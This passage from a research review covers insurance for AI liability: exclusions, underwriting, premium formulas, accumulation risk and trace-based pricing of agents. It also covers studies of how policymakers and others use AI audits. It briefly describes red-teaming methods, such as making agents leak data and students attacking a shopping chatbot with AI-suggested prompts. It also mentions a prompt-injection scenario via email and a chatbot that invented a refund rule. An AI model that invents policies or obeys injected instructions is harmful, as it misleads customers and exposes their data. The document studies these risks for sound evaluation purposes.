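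Some exclusions go further than ISO's. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans, removes cover for any liability from using or developing AI. It applies even when a policyholder fails to notice that somebody else's material came from AI. In the United Kingdom, however, some insurers are replacing silent cover with wording that expressly includes AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

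Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, argued in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that without exclusions, insurers would have to carry a risk they cannot price, and some would stop insuring the client at all. Lyons adds that AI may be harder to price than ordinary carelessness because a badly adjusted AI vision system on a production line can pass an entire defective run, leading to thousands of identical claims where there would have been one bad unit.

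John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, objects that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In the same article, Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argues that where AI is just a new form of an old risk, it will be impossible to separate it from the other causes of a loss. In the recruiter's case, for example, a model drew the pictures, an employee chose which to use, a manager approved the advertisement, and a job board decided who saw it. An exclusion for losses "arising out of" AI could easily lead to a dispute about how much each of these contributed to the loss.

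Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so its objection to wide exclusions is unsurprising. The objection is still a good one, but it applies only to broad wording. No leading case has tested the new forms, so nobody yet knows how courts will read them.

Doyle also said that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". *Gallagher Re*, a Captive.com article about that reinsurance broker's report on AI liability, describes a survey in which one in five insurance professionals said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses. Doyle's statement and the one-in-five figure can both be true, because one professional may have hundreds of clients.

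An insurer can exclude a client's AI from cover without testing it, and the exclusion applies equally to careful and reckless firms. A capability audit can affect the insurer's decision only if the insurer is willing to cover some firms and not others, or to vary the price between firms.

### Cover that names AI

Several insurers do sell affirmative cover. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a contract for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, available from 1 January 2027. It pays after an "AI Incident", which can mean that an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces unsafe output. Algorithmic discrimination can also count, so a claim over the recruiter's advertisements might qualify. The contract may cover claims by other people as well as the client's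 own costs, such as unrecovered funds or the bill for an agent stuck in a loop.

The amounts of coverage available are still modest. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits (the most a contract will pay) at $50 million, a tenth or a hundredth of what they expect the largest users to need. They also describe the products as expensive and often narrow. In August 2026, Rosanes found no "admitted" product (one sold under a state's normal licensing and approval rules) to replace the coverage that the exclusions had removed from contractors' insurance.

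Sellers of affirmative cover disagree about whether they need to test the systems they insure. *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, from Risk & Insurance, reports that Armilla, which two established insurers back, requires ongoing assessments of model quality. Testudo, which launched in January 2026, planned to sell cover without "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", the American independent insurance agents' association. Testudo would insure only firms that use other companies' systems, not firms that develop or customise models.

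Testudo's choice is evidence against a simple version of the claim by Sagar and colleagues that insurers need an accessible way to audit models. An insurer can limit its risk by choosing which kinds of client to accept and how much to cover, so it can probably do without an audit if the sums are small. An insurer asked to cover hundreds of millions would have more reason to find out how the system behaves.

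### What an underwriter asks

Trout and colleagues propose that underwriters start with what an AI system does when deciding whether to accept the risk and on what terms. Underwriters would ask whether customers use the system or only staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how much a human checks. They would also ask whether several agents work together, whether the system handles text, code, images or speech, how open-ended its task is, and how far its output departs from its input. Summarising a document for a lawyer and trading shares for a broker could involve the same model and safeguards, but the possible losses are very different.

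The next questions are who is responsible for AI risk, what powers and track record they have, and whether they can explain the main safeguards on the firm's own agents. Trout and colleagues think questions about personnel may be among the most useful an underwriter can ask. They suggest asking about the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three dangerous permissions: to process untrusted input, to read private data, and to communicate externally or make important changes. An agent with all three could read a malicious email, look up a customer's records and send them to the attacker.

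The rest of the list covers controls and records. An underwriter would want to see how the firm releases and reverses updates, what its AI agents have permission to do, and its test and incident logs. The underwriter would also want to know how often human reviewers overrule the system, because a reviewer who has never overruled it may be checking very little.

Hardly any of this would appear in a failure landscape. Sagar and colleagues' tool could show that a generator goes wrong when depicting scientists, but not whether anyone at the recruiter looks at the pictures before publishing them. Like insurance supervisors, underwriters mostly ask about the organisation. But they also have a particular reason to want tests, because clients often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and an annual form soon goes out of date.

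Underwriters may also be too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. They find this gap worrying, but the surveys asked different people different questions, and governance can be adequate without being mature.

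### What four kinds of test would add

Benchmarks help an underwriter screen applicants initially or notice that a new model is much worse at following instructions than the last one. They are a poor basis for pricing a particular contract because they test the model on standard tasks, while the client will use it for other tasks.

A performance evaluation tests the client's own system instead. For a customer-service agent, the tester might run thousands of typical enquiries and count how often the agent invents a refund rule, as Air Canada's chatbot did in 2022. The airline had to honour that rule. The count gives an estimate of how often the system fails, which an insurer would normally get from past claims.

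In red teaming, testers might try to make the system leak its most sensitive data or approve the largest payment it can. Trout and colleagues say that this puts an upper bound on the severity of a loss. The bound is loose, because a team that extracts 10,000 customer records has not ruled out a larger loss. It is much firmer if the system's permissions enforce it, for example if the agent cannot pay out more than $500 whatever anyone tells it.

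The fourth test is fault injection, which Trout and colleagues call chaos testing. Testers deliberately break one part of a system and watch how the rest responds. In a system of several agents, they might make one produce false data and see whether the others notice, stop safely or pass the error on. This helps insurers because a mistake that another agent catches may cost nothing, while the same mistake repeated through a payments system could be ruinous.

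An automated explorer like the one Sagar and colleagues built is closest to red teaming, because it deliberately looks for failures. It could help an underwriter find expensive ones, but estimating a failure rate from the number it finds takes further statistical work.

All these tests have to be repeated. Trout and colleagues say that testing methods, models and their weaknesses change from month to month, and some standards already require tests every quarter. An insurance contract usually lasts a year, so the client may replace the system tested at the start before the contract ends.

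### From test results to a premium

Trout and colleagues combine these inputs in a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss, the amount the insurer would pay on average, and the next three adjust it. Dividing by one minus the margin makes the insurer's profit a fixed share of the premium. The values here are invented.

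| Term | Meaning | Where the figure would come from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cost of one failure that causes a loss | Incident and claims data, with red teaming for the worst cases | $2,000 |
| Probability | Chance that one use causes a loss | Performance evaluations, until there are enough claims | 0.0005 |
| Exposure | Number of uses the contract covers | Usage records; otherwise revenue or company size | 100,000 |
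| System | Adjustment for design and safeguards | Underwriter's questions and audits | 0.9 |
| Sector | Adjustment for the client's line of business | Nature of the work and its regulation | 1.2 |
| Accumulation | Extra charge for one cause that hits many clients | Models of possible catastrophes | 1.3 |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium kept as profit | The insurer's choice | 10% |

The expected loss is $2,000 × 0.0005 × 100,000, or $100,000 a year from 50 losses. The safeguards lower it to $90,000, the sector raises it to $108,000 and the accumulation charge raises it to $140,400. Dividing by 0.9 gives a premium of $156,000.

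Now suppose that the tests can only place the probability between 0.0001 and 0.001. With everything else unchanged, the premium could be as low as $31,200 or as high as $312,000. If the insurer charged $156,000 and the true probability was 0.001, its expected loss would be $200,000 before any of the adjustments. If the true probability was 0.0001, the client would be paying nearly eight times the expected loss and might well go elsewhere. Since clients often know their own systems better than the insurer does, those with riskier systems would tend to stay.

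The failure rate is likely to matter more than any other term that a test can inform. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineers' safety reports. A tenfold uncertainty about the failure rate affects the price far more than either adjustment. An insurer that uses this formula therefore most needs a test to provide a reasonably narrow estimate of how often the client's system will cause a loss.

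A performance evaluation measures how often an AI agent fails, but an insurer needs to know how often it causes a loss, and most failures don't cause one. Suppose the agent gives a wrong answer in 1% of uses and one wrong answer in twenty leads to a loss. The probability of a loss is then 0.0005 per use. Testing can supply the 1%, but the one in twenty depends on whether customers act on the answer, whether staff catch it and whether anyone complains, so it can only come from experience with real customers.

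The adjustments can also count the same thing twice. If the tester evaluated the complete system with its safeguards switched on, the probability already reflects them, and a further 10% discount credits the client twice. The sector can also count twice, once through the severity of a financial error and again through the multiplier. Trout and colleagues intend the system factor for features whose effect on losses is hard to measure. This is reasonable, but it makes much of the price depend on the underwriter's judgement.

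Exposure is easier to measure. Insurers often estimate it from company size or revenue, but a large firm may use AI only to summarise internal documents while a small one has agents talking to every customer. Trout and colleagues would prefer direct records, such as the number of requests the client sends to the model. They compare these to the devices car insurers use to charge by driving behaviour. Light users would pay less and might buy cover they now find too expensive.

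The formula also gives the same result for many small losses and one large loss if their averages are equal. A 1% chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $100,000 too, but the insurer needs far more capital to be sure of paying it. Insurers can measure the difference by the average loss in the worst 5% of years, which is about $130,000 for 50 independent losses of $2,000 in a typical year and $2 million for the single large loss.

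### Pricing agents from records of their actions

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, include this worst-case average in their premium. They estimate losses from traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent's actions during a task. They set a separate price for each combination of task and customer, because the same command can be harmless in a test environment and very expensive in a bank.

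Their method first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It then scores the action on five features: how hard it is to undo, how far the damage could spread, how uncertain its effects are, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. The score for the first feature multiplies the others, so an action that changes nothing scores zero. The method combines the action scores into one score for the whole trace, giving extra weight to the worst actions, and converts that into a probability of a claim. The customer's assets and the kind of task determine the size of the claim. Finally, the method subtracts the deductible, which the customer pays, and applies the contract's limit. Every step follows written rules, with no language model acting as judge, so a customer or claims adjuster can dispute any of them.

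Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks for four types of customer. A flat price for the product differed from the expected claim by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for a price based on the customer, task and trace. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial customers received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. The low-risk customers in the simulation then left, which raised the flat price for those who remained.

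They also used 1,000 real traces from coding agents, to which they attached customer types and dollar values. Better pricing did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium only changes who pays for them. Stopping risky actions for review, or running them in isolation first, cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. This approach did as well as a panel of AI reviewers while checking 18.8% of tasks instead of 51.3%.

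The $569 figure is less impressive than it looks. No insurer has supplied a history of settled claims for AI agents, so the losses in the test came from the study's own rules, and the prices were close to what those rules implied. Experts reviewed 300 of the labels the rules produced and accepted 295 unchanged. This suggests the rules are sensible, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not confirm the size of the losses. They present their results as evidence about which pricing methods work better, not as rates an insurer could charge.

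The trace score did less well on a harder test, identifying which runs failed. On 5,000 coding traces, it ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time (AUC 0.637), compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same traces reached an AUC of 0.676, so the simple rules only partly explain the weakness. Prices also worked less well for unfamiliar types of customer. When the method was calibrated on the other types and then used to price financial customers, it still beat the flat price, but its average error was $1,890, and there were only 41 such traces.

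Xu and colleagues limit their claim to agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and a set of comparable traces. They think a general-purpose agent is not insurable as such, because an insurer could not tell which past cases resemble the next one. The method also needs access to the client's logs, so it is of little use for a client that has not yet started using its agent. An insurer would still need to test that client's agent before launch, and could use records later.

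### One cause and many claims

Even a perfect estimate of each client's risk would leave out accumulation risk. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss from AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten a year, or $10 million, and will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If instead all 1,000 clients use the same model and every loss would come from the same fault in it, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

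An auditor who examined any one of those firms would find a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in both cases. The cases differ in what the firms have in common, which an audit of a single firm cannot reveal.

Selling more contracts does not eliminate the risk from a common event. Xu and colleagues show that when such an event has probability q, the variance of the average loss per client approaches q(1 − q) times the square of the difference between the average loss with the event and without it as the number of clients grows. In the example, this gives a standard deviation of about $99,500 per client, however many clients there are. If losses were independent, it would be about $3,100 for 1,000 clients and would keep falling as clients were added.

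The common cause is easy to imagine because so few companies supply the models. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the enterprise market for access to foundation models. Gallagher's *AI liability not so silent* makes the same point about silent cover, where insurers may not know which clients depend on which supplier. Other causes don't require a fault in any one model. For instance, agents from different firms could react to each other's actions and produce an unintended feedback loop.

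Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk from AI is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but they expect this to change quickly. Their most practical suggestion is to exclude losses caused by a failure of the supplier's model and cover those caused by the client's own system. That would remove much of the common risk, but it would also remove cover for a model's false statements, one of the things clients most want to insure. The exclusion would also be hard to apply without good logs, because an invented refund rule, for example, could result from a model failure or a badly configured application.

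Policy limits often apply to each "event", which creates a related problem for insurers. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two towers counted as one event or two. If one bad dataset leads a model to give the same wrong advice to 5,000 customers, it is similarly unclear whether that is one loss or 5,000. Trout and colleagues suggest that contracts should specify in advance how to count such losses.

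A failure landscape maps the faults in a model. If the model is widely used, the map would apply, at least in part, to every client that built on it, so one test could inform thousands of contracts. The insurer would also have to know which version of the model each client uses and which clients have safeguards that would stop the fault. This information is not technically difficult to record, but it has to come from the clients or their suppliers.

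### A fire grade for AI

Underwriters cannot examine every small business by hand, so Trout and colleagues propose a composite score modelled on fire insurance. ISO's Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which grew out of a 1915 grading schedule, scores communities from 0 to 105.5 points on how well their emergency communications, fire department equipment and training, and water supply meet recognised standards. Property insurers use the result in pricing, and a better grade means lower premiums. A companion schedule uses more than 1,200 pieces of data to grade how well communities adopt and enforce building codes.

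An equivalent score for an AI agent could combine how current its safeguards are, how well the firm monitors it, how it performed under stress and how good the firm's governance is. Insurers could easily compare clients, and firms could see which improvements would lower their premiums. Regulators and customers could read the score too, so it is perhaps the most accessible form an audit result could take.

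The comparison has limits. Unlike a town's water supply, an AI system can change with a software update, and insurers do not have a century of AI losses to check scores against, as they do with fires. The fire grade also describes the town, so an insurer still has to look at the individual building. Likewise, an insurer would need facts about the client's use of AI as well as a score. Adding up points can also hide a serious weakness, since a firm's excellent paperwork could offset an agent's failed stress tests.

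To show that the schedules work, Trout and colleagues cite a National Institute of Building Sciences finding that adopting updated building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. This is good evidence for the codes, but it does not show how well a community's grade predicts losses to its buildings. An insurer would need to know how well an AI score predicts losses.

### Whether test scores predict claims

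Nobody has yet shown that any of these tests predicts insurance claims for AI. Trout and colleagues imply this in their plan for the market's first stage, when insurers would learn from frequent audits which controls reduce losses and which evaluations are most predictive. They recommend using test scores in pricing before insurers have learned this. They see the alternative as waiting for claims data that may be out of date by the time it is good enough to use.

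Trout and colleagues' evidence from cyber insurance is suggestive at best. Among the twenty largest American insurance groups, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios (the share of premiums spent paying claims and defending against them) did far better than the market every year from 2018 to 2024. Trout and colleagues attribute part of this to careful selection of clients and help with security. But they define the top quarter by its loss ratio, so it has to come out ahead each year, and some of the gap could be luck or a different mix of clients. They also acknowledge that many scholars doubt cyber insurers have done much to reduce harm.

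AIUC, which is making this argument, would profit from a larger market for specialist AI cover. It also publishes AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents that requires the kind of quarterly testing the report recommends. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that some in the industry have questioned the report's warnings for this reason, and that the report acknowledged the criticism. Its many co-authors include people from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies, but only Trout takes responsibility for all of its claims. Miles Brundage, who led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, is another co-author, so the two reports are not independent evidence that insurers will want audits.

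This is a reason to discount the report's forecasts of demand more than its arithmetic. The formula is standard insurance practice with new inputs, and AIUC is not the only evidence that silent cover and exclusions exist. The doubtful step is predicting claims from test scores. Insurers could check it by recording test results when they sell a contract and comparing them with later losses. Silent cover makes that difficult because claims files may never mention that AI was involved. Exclusions also make it difficult, because an insurer that pays no AI claims learns little about what they cost.

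## What readers and users of audits say in interviews and do in trials

An insurer can price a risk from an audit only if someone there understands the result, and regulators and legislatures have much the same need. Researchers have studied this by interviewing people who write and use evaluations, and by recording how people used auditing tools they were given. Most participants have been engineers, researchers and students.

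### What audit reports leave out

The reports themselves are part of the difficulty. For *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues read 25 papers on AI evaluation to work out what a reader needs to know about a test besides its result. They turned the answer into a template, the audit card, which auditors can publish separately or add to an existing report. Auditors use the card to report on six subjects, and throughout it they should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings.

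Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025. On each subject, a report got 2 for a full account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. They also checked which of 21 governance frameworks call for the same information. The frameworks were laws and bills, official guidance, international declarations and AI companies' own safety policies.

| Subject | What an audit card records | Average score of 20 reports (0 to 2) | Frameworks that cover it (of 21) |
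|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Expertise, accreditation and background | 0.75 | 11 |
| Scope | Version and parts tested, aim, type of test, plans to repeat it, obsolescence criteria | 1.25 | 15 |
| Method | Set-up, why the test measures the capability, how to read the scores | 1.15 | 13 |
| Access and resources | Black-box or white-box access, safeguards on or off, time, money and computing power | 0.35 | 2 |
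| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditors, conflicts of interest, limits on what they may disclose | 0.15 | 8 |
| Review and communication | Independent review, a contact for corrections, a plain summary, definitions | 1.10 | 16 |

The overall average, which includes the scores for justifications, assumptions and limitations, was 0.86 out of 2. Readers could usually find out what the auditors had tested and how. Only seven of the 20 reports described the auditors' access or resources, all minimally. Only three gave any information on integrity, mostly about people hired to provide a human comparison rather than the auditors. None gave obsolescence criteria, which are the conditions under which a result stops being valid, such as a model update.

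If an audit report has no criteria for when its result becomes obsolete, an insurer selling a one-year contract cannot tell whether the result still applies in month six. A legislator might find "no serious failures" reassuring without knowing that the auditor had three days and black-box access.

The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could get full marks for review if its writers explained that nobody had reviewed it. Thirteen of the 20 documents were developers' own papers and model cards (short standard descriptions of a model), which are not audits in the sense of examinations for outsiders. But the seven reports from outside evaluators scored only slightly higher, averaging about 1.0 against 0.8 for the developers' documents.

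The scores for frameworks are even cruder because they record only whether a framework covers a subject. The EU's rules got full marks, although Staufer and colleagues note that the draft Code of Practice they read did not require a developer's report to disclose conflicts of interest. The only other framework that covered access was the *International AI Safety Report*, which is not binding.

All of this dates from early 2025. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much larger survey, with about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, but it covers benchmarks, not audits. For 96.5% of the distinct results, the public record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's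 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

### Whether policymakers read the reports

Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts but left two out of the analysis because those conversations were off the record. Of the other eight, one worked in government. Most of the rest designed, wrote or supported evaluations, and two did research on evaluation policy. Staufer and colleagues concluded from these interviews that reports serve evaluators more than policymakers, who lack time and technical knowledge and often read them only at a high level.

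They attribute this to two interviewees, a policy researcher and a person who supports the development of evaluations. The conclusion about policymakers is plausible, but it comes from people who work near them rather than from policymakers themselves.

Kevin Wei of RAND, a think tank that writes its AI evaluations mainly for policymakers, gives a similar account. In his talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (Wei, 2025), he said that a policymaker with many other urgent problems may have "like a minute" for a one-page summary. He advised evaluators to choose a capability that policymakers care about and can act on, for example through export controls. A number alone is of little use to policymakers, so evaluators should connect it to a specific risk and to possible responses.

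Wei also described a trade-off between realism and cost. Multiple-choice tests are the cheapest and least realistic. Open-ended questions, long tasks with many steps, and trials that compare people working with and without an AI model are progressively more realistic and more expensive. So policymakers would learn the most about real-world effects from the evidence that is hardest to keep up to date.

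If the one-minute estimate is about right, no policymaker will read a full audit card, whose checklist runs to dozens of questions, though an adviser might. Wei's advice on choosing capabilities also has a drawback he did not discuss. Evaluators who test mainly what policymakers already worry about are less likely to show them a problem they had not thought of.

Reuel and colleagues built a website with a summary view for regulators and other non-technical readers who are short of time. They interviewed 12 people in early 2026, and all the policy interviewees said that policymakers needed clear takeaways. Where the research view lists missing settings, the summary view has a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also has short notes on what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

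One policy interviewee thought the time saved was "huge". Reuel and colleagues have not yet tested usability systematically, so nobody knows whether readers who see the caveat give the score less weight.

### Scores that rank models

Brevity would not help if the score measured the wrong thing. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy.

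All of them used benchmarks to compare models. For the researchers, beating the previous method was often enough. The product and policy participants wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular purpose, and most did not think they could learn this from a benchmark. A poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it approved.

One policy participant, a research scientist, told Hardy and colleagues that informing policy requires understanding "the absolute capabilities, rather than the relative capabilities" of AI systems. He added that assessing risk in absolute terms is much harder, because people will use a model for things that no benchmark covers. Another participant liked to compare a model with the time a person would need for the same task. An engineer who built benchmarks for industry said that if models score 70 to 80% on a legal test,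 they look unreliable next to a target of 95% but very good next to people who score 60%.

The image generators that drew most scientists as men raise the same problem. The newest of the four versions of Stable Diffusion drew a smaller share of scientists as men than the version before it. A legislator can tell from this that the model has changed in the right direction, but not whether the result is acceptable. Wei also warned that small increases in a dangerous capability from one model to the next can hide a large total increase.

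Only three participants worked in policy, and the quotations about policy come from two of them, both research scientists. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees may have given answers that made them look competent, and that few people who had rejected benchmarks took part. One software developer had never seen anybody launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark, but a research engineer called a very bad score a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

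### Three questions to ask about a claim

A reader who cannot judge a test can still ask whether it supports the claims made about it. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford guide for policymakers, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest asking exactly what the claim is, what the developer tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

The guide offers five checks for answering the last question. The reader asks whether the test covers all the relevant cases, agrees with an established measure, actually measures the ability in question and holds up in other settings. The fifth check is about the consequences of using the result, such as whether it puts some groups at a disadvantage.

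Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA as an example. It is a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with doctorates get about 65% of them right. Suppose a developer reports a high score and says that its model has general graduate-level reasoning ability. Because GPQA covers only multiple-choice questions in three sciences, the developer would also need results from tests of other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles, and evidence that GPQA scores track performance in real graduate examinations.

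To support the more modest claim that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences, the test would still need to cover more fields, such as medicine and engineering, and include open-ended questions. The score mostly supports the claim that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three subjects.

These questions need no mathematics, so a non-specialist can use the guide, which is probably the most accessible of the tools here. The questions would also help with claims about image generators, where "these four versions of Stable Diffusion draw most scientists as men" passes easily but "image generators draw every profession as male" does not.

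But a reader who asks whether a test supports a claim may still be unable to find out. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that a total score cannot show whether a model did well through real ability, faulty questions or having seen the answers in training. Somebody has to check the individual questions and responses, which testers routinely discard once they have the total. A legislator's aide could ask a developer for them but would need a specialist to examine them. Salaudeen and colleagues also describe their own ratings of GPQA as subjective, and they report no trial of the guide with policymakers.

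### Students as auditors

Other researchers have tested whether people without specialist training can run an audit as well as read one. In the study behind *WeAudit* (2025), 45 students at an American university spent three weeks auditing image generators with a system that guides people through audits of generative AI. Another 84 people, recruited online, checked their reports, and ten industry practitioners reviewed the results. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and that the practitioners considered the reports useful enough to act on. Several of Park's colleagues also built WeAudit, so this assessment is not independent.

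Park and colleagues then added AI helpers. Their system, Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), divides an audit into six tasks. They based this division on earlier research and 15 meetings with practitioners in online retail.

| Task | Who does it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking up attacks | Person with AI help | The AI suggests messages; the auditor sends, edits or ignores them |
| Reading replies and choosing what to try next | Person alone | The auditor continues, changes direction or stops |
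| Spotting failures | Person with AI help | The AI flags possible failures; the auditor confirms or dismisses them |
| Writing the report | Person with AI help | The AI writes a draft; the auditor edits and submits it |
| Combining reports | AI alone | The AI groups findings by attack, failure and product |
| Deciding which failures matter | Person alone | A practitioner at the company reviews the grouped findings |

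The auditors were 71 students from one course at an American university. Their backgrounds ranged from computer science to public policy and business, and most had never done any red teaming. Each spent 12 minutes attacking a shopping chatbot with AI help and 12 minutes without it, and the order varied between students.

With AI help, the average student's success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Students also tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5. As a group, they covered every kind of attack and every type of failure even without help, so the AI mainly widened the range each student covered. Thirty students did better with help and six did worse. The other 35, almost half, recorded no successful attack either way.

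The rise in success is less certain than it looks, because the students judged for themselves whether an attack had succeeded. The AI helper flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, which could have made students more inclined to judge an attack successful. Students rated 43% of assisted attempts as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of unassisted ones.

Even the attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded more often in the assisted sessions (12.9%) than in the unassisted ones (4.4%). The students may have learned from the AI's suggestions, as some of them said, or they may have judged the replies more harshly. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the outcomes without knowing which session each conversation came from, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

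Students often adopted the AI's conclusions, which is more worrying for anyone who would rely on such an audit. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word, and when the AI flagged a failure, they chose the same category as the AI 96% of the time. They did not accept everything, since they counted only 51 of the 310 assisted attempts as successful. But one student admitted to not having spent "much time actually thinking about it". Some unedited drafts may have been good already, and 12 minutes in a classroom is little time for editing. Still, a reader who saw a person's name on one of these reports would probably overestimate how much of the judgement was that person's.

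HAAC's design left the final judgement to people at every important stage, but in the trial they exercised it most when the AI offered ideas and least when it gave a finished answer.

### Developers as readers of the law

*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) tested a tool for checking compliance. A developer fills in a description of an AI system, and a language model compares the description with five legal texts, including the EU's AI Act and Colorado's AI Act. The tool then produces a colour-coded map of likely violations, with suggested fixes. This takes under two minutes and costs about $3.

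Twelve AI practitioners tried PASTA on systems they had worked on. On average, they took about 28 minutes to write the description and less than seven to connect the risks in the report to parts of their system. They found the results clear and useful. But all 12 were developers, so the trial shows that engineers can use a simplified version of the law, not whether legislators, regulators and insurers can use a simplified version of the engineering, which is roughly what the claim by Sagar and colleagues requires.

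Yang and colleagues also had three lawyers rate 324 pairings of a legal article with part of a system's description. PASTA scored how badly the system violated the article on a scale from 0 to 5, and its score was within one point of the lawyers' median in 94% of cases. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because most of the violations were minor or absent, and the tool tended to underestimate the severe ones, which a regulator would care about most. PASTA also works only from what the developer has written, so it would miss any fault the developer had not noticed or mentioned.

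No published trial appears to have had legislators, regulators or underwriters use an audit tool, or read an audit report, and then make a decision. The nearest study, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), reports interviews with 24 experts about a tool that scores proposals for AI policy. Six of them worked in government or had recently done so. They discussed the tool's design and possible uses for half an hour each, but did not rely on it at work. The experts found the weights behind the scores too abstract to criticise as numbers. This is a bad sign for a composite audit score like the proposed fire grade for AI, because its users may have no useful opinion on how to construct it.

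### What a few volunteers can establish

The samples of policy people are tiny. If a researcher picked five policy staff at random and all five agreed that they needed shorter summaries, the true share who agree could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. With three people, it could be as low as 37%. The real samples are weaker evidence than random ones, because the researchers chose participants for their expertise or found them through other participants, and people who agree to talk about evaluations probably care more about them than their colleagues do.

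The studies also confirm each other less than they seem to. Anka Reuel of Stanford co-wrote *Audit Cards*, *More than Marketing?*, *Validating Claims About AI* and *Evaluation Cards*, so agreement among these four papers is weaker evidence than agreement among papers from four separate teams.

Small interview studies are good at finding problems. If one experienced interviewee points out that a legislator cannot tell from a ranking whether a model is safe enough, the point holds however many others would have made it. But these studies are poor at showing how common a problem is or which solution people would use. Interviewees can easily ask for more context, better provenance and a shorter summary, but they might not read any of it if it were provided.

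Trials can reveal this difference between what people say and what they do, as HAAC did with the unedited reports. A similar trial with legislators' staff or underwriters would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give half of them an audit summary with its main caveat and the other half the same summary without it, then check whether the two groups' recommendations or prices differed.

### An intermediary instead of a tool

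One could reply that legislators, regulators and insurers don't need to run an audit or understand one in detail, because they can rely on someone they trust to do so. Much of the evidence supports this. A policymaker with a minute to spare will depend on whoever wrote the summary, and legislators already learn about AI mostly from witnesses, commissioned experts and audit offices.

Many people also offer to help officials. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) measures the evidence that companies, researchers and others put into public comments on US federal AI policy. Commenters varied widely in how much evidence they supplied and of what kind, but many were well informed and heavily engaged. The study mostly covers the supply of evidence, so it doesn't show what officials do with it or whether they can tell an honest broker from a well-prepared lobbyist.

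They would have trouble doing so from most audit reports. Interviewees told Staufer and colleagues that people currently judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and past work. A reader who relies on an intermediary most needs to know who chose the auditors, who paid them and what access they had, and reports omit these facts more often than any others. Such a reader has less need for a full technical report, but more need for those few lines of the audit card.

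Intermediaries also need tools. Park and colleagues showed the students' findings to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online retail. The practitioners wanted to know how much the audit had covered and whether the AI helpers were up to date, and they wanted to be able to repeat a successful attack after a repair. One asked who had taken part. One of them worried that AI-written attacks tend to converge on the average. That concern is reasonable for HAAC, because its helpers ran on the same family of models as the chatbot they attacked.

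This is some of the best support in these studies for what Sagar and colleagues proposed. A failure landscape records what the testers have and haven't tried, which is close to the coverage the four practitioners asked for. But they were specialists who wanted it for a cycle of testing and repair, which is much closer to an engineer's work than to a legislator's.

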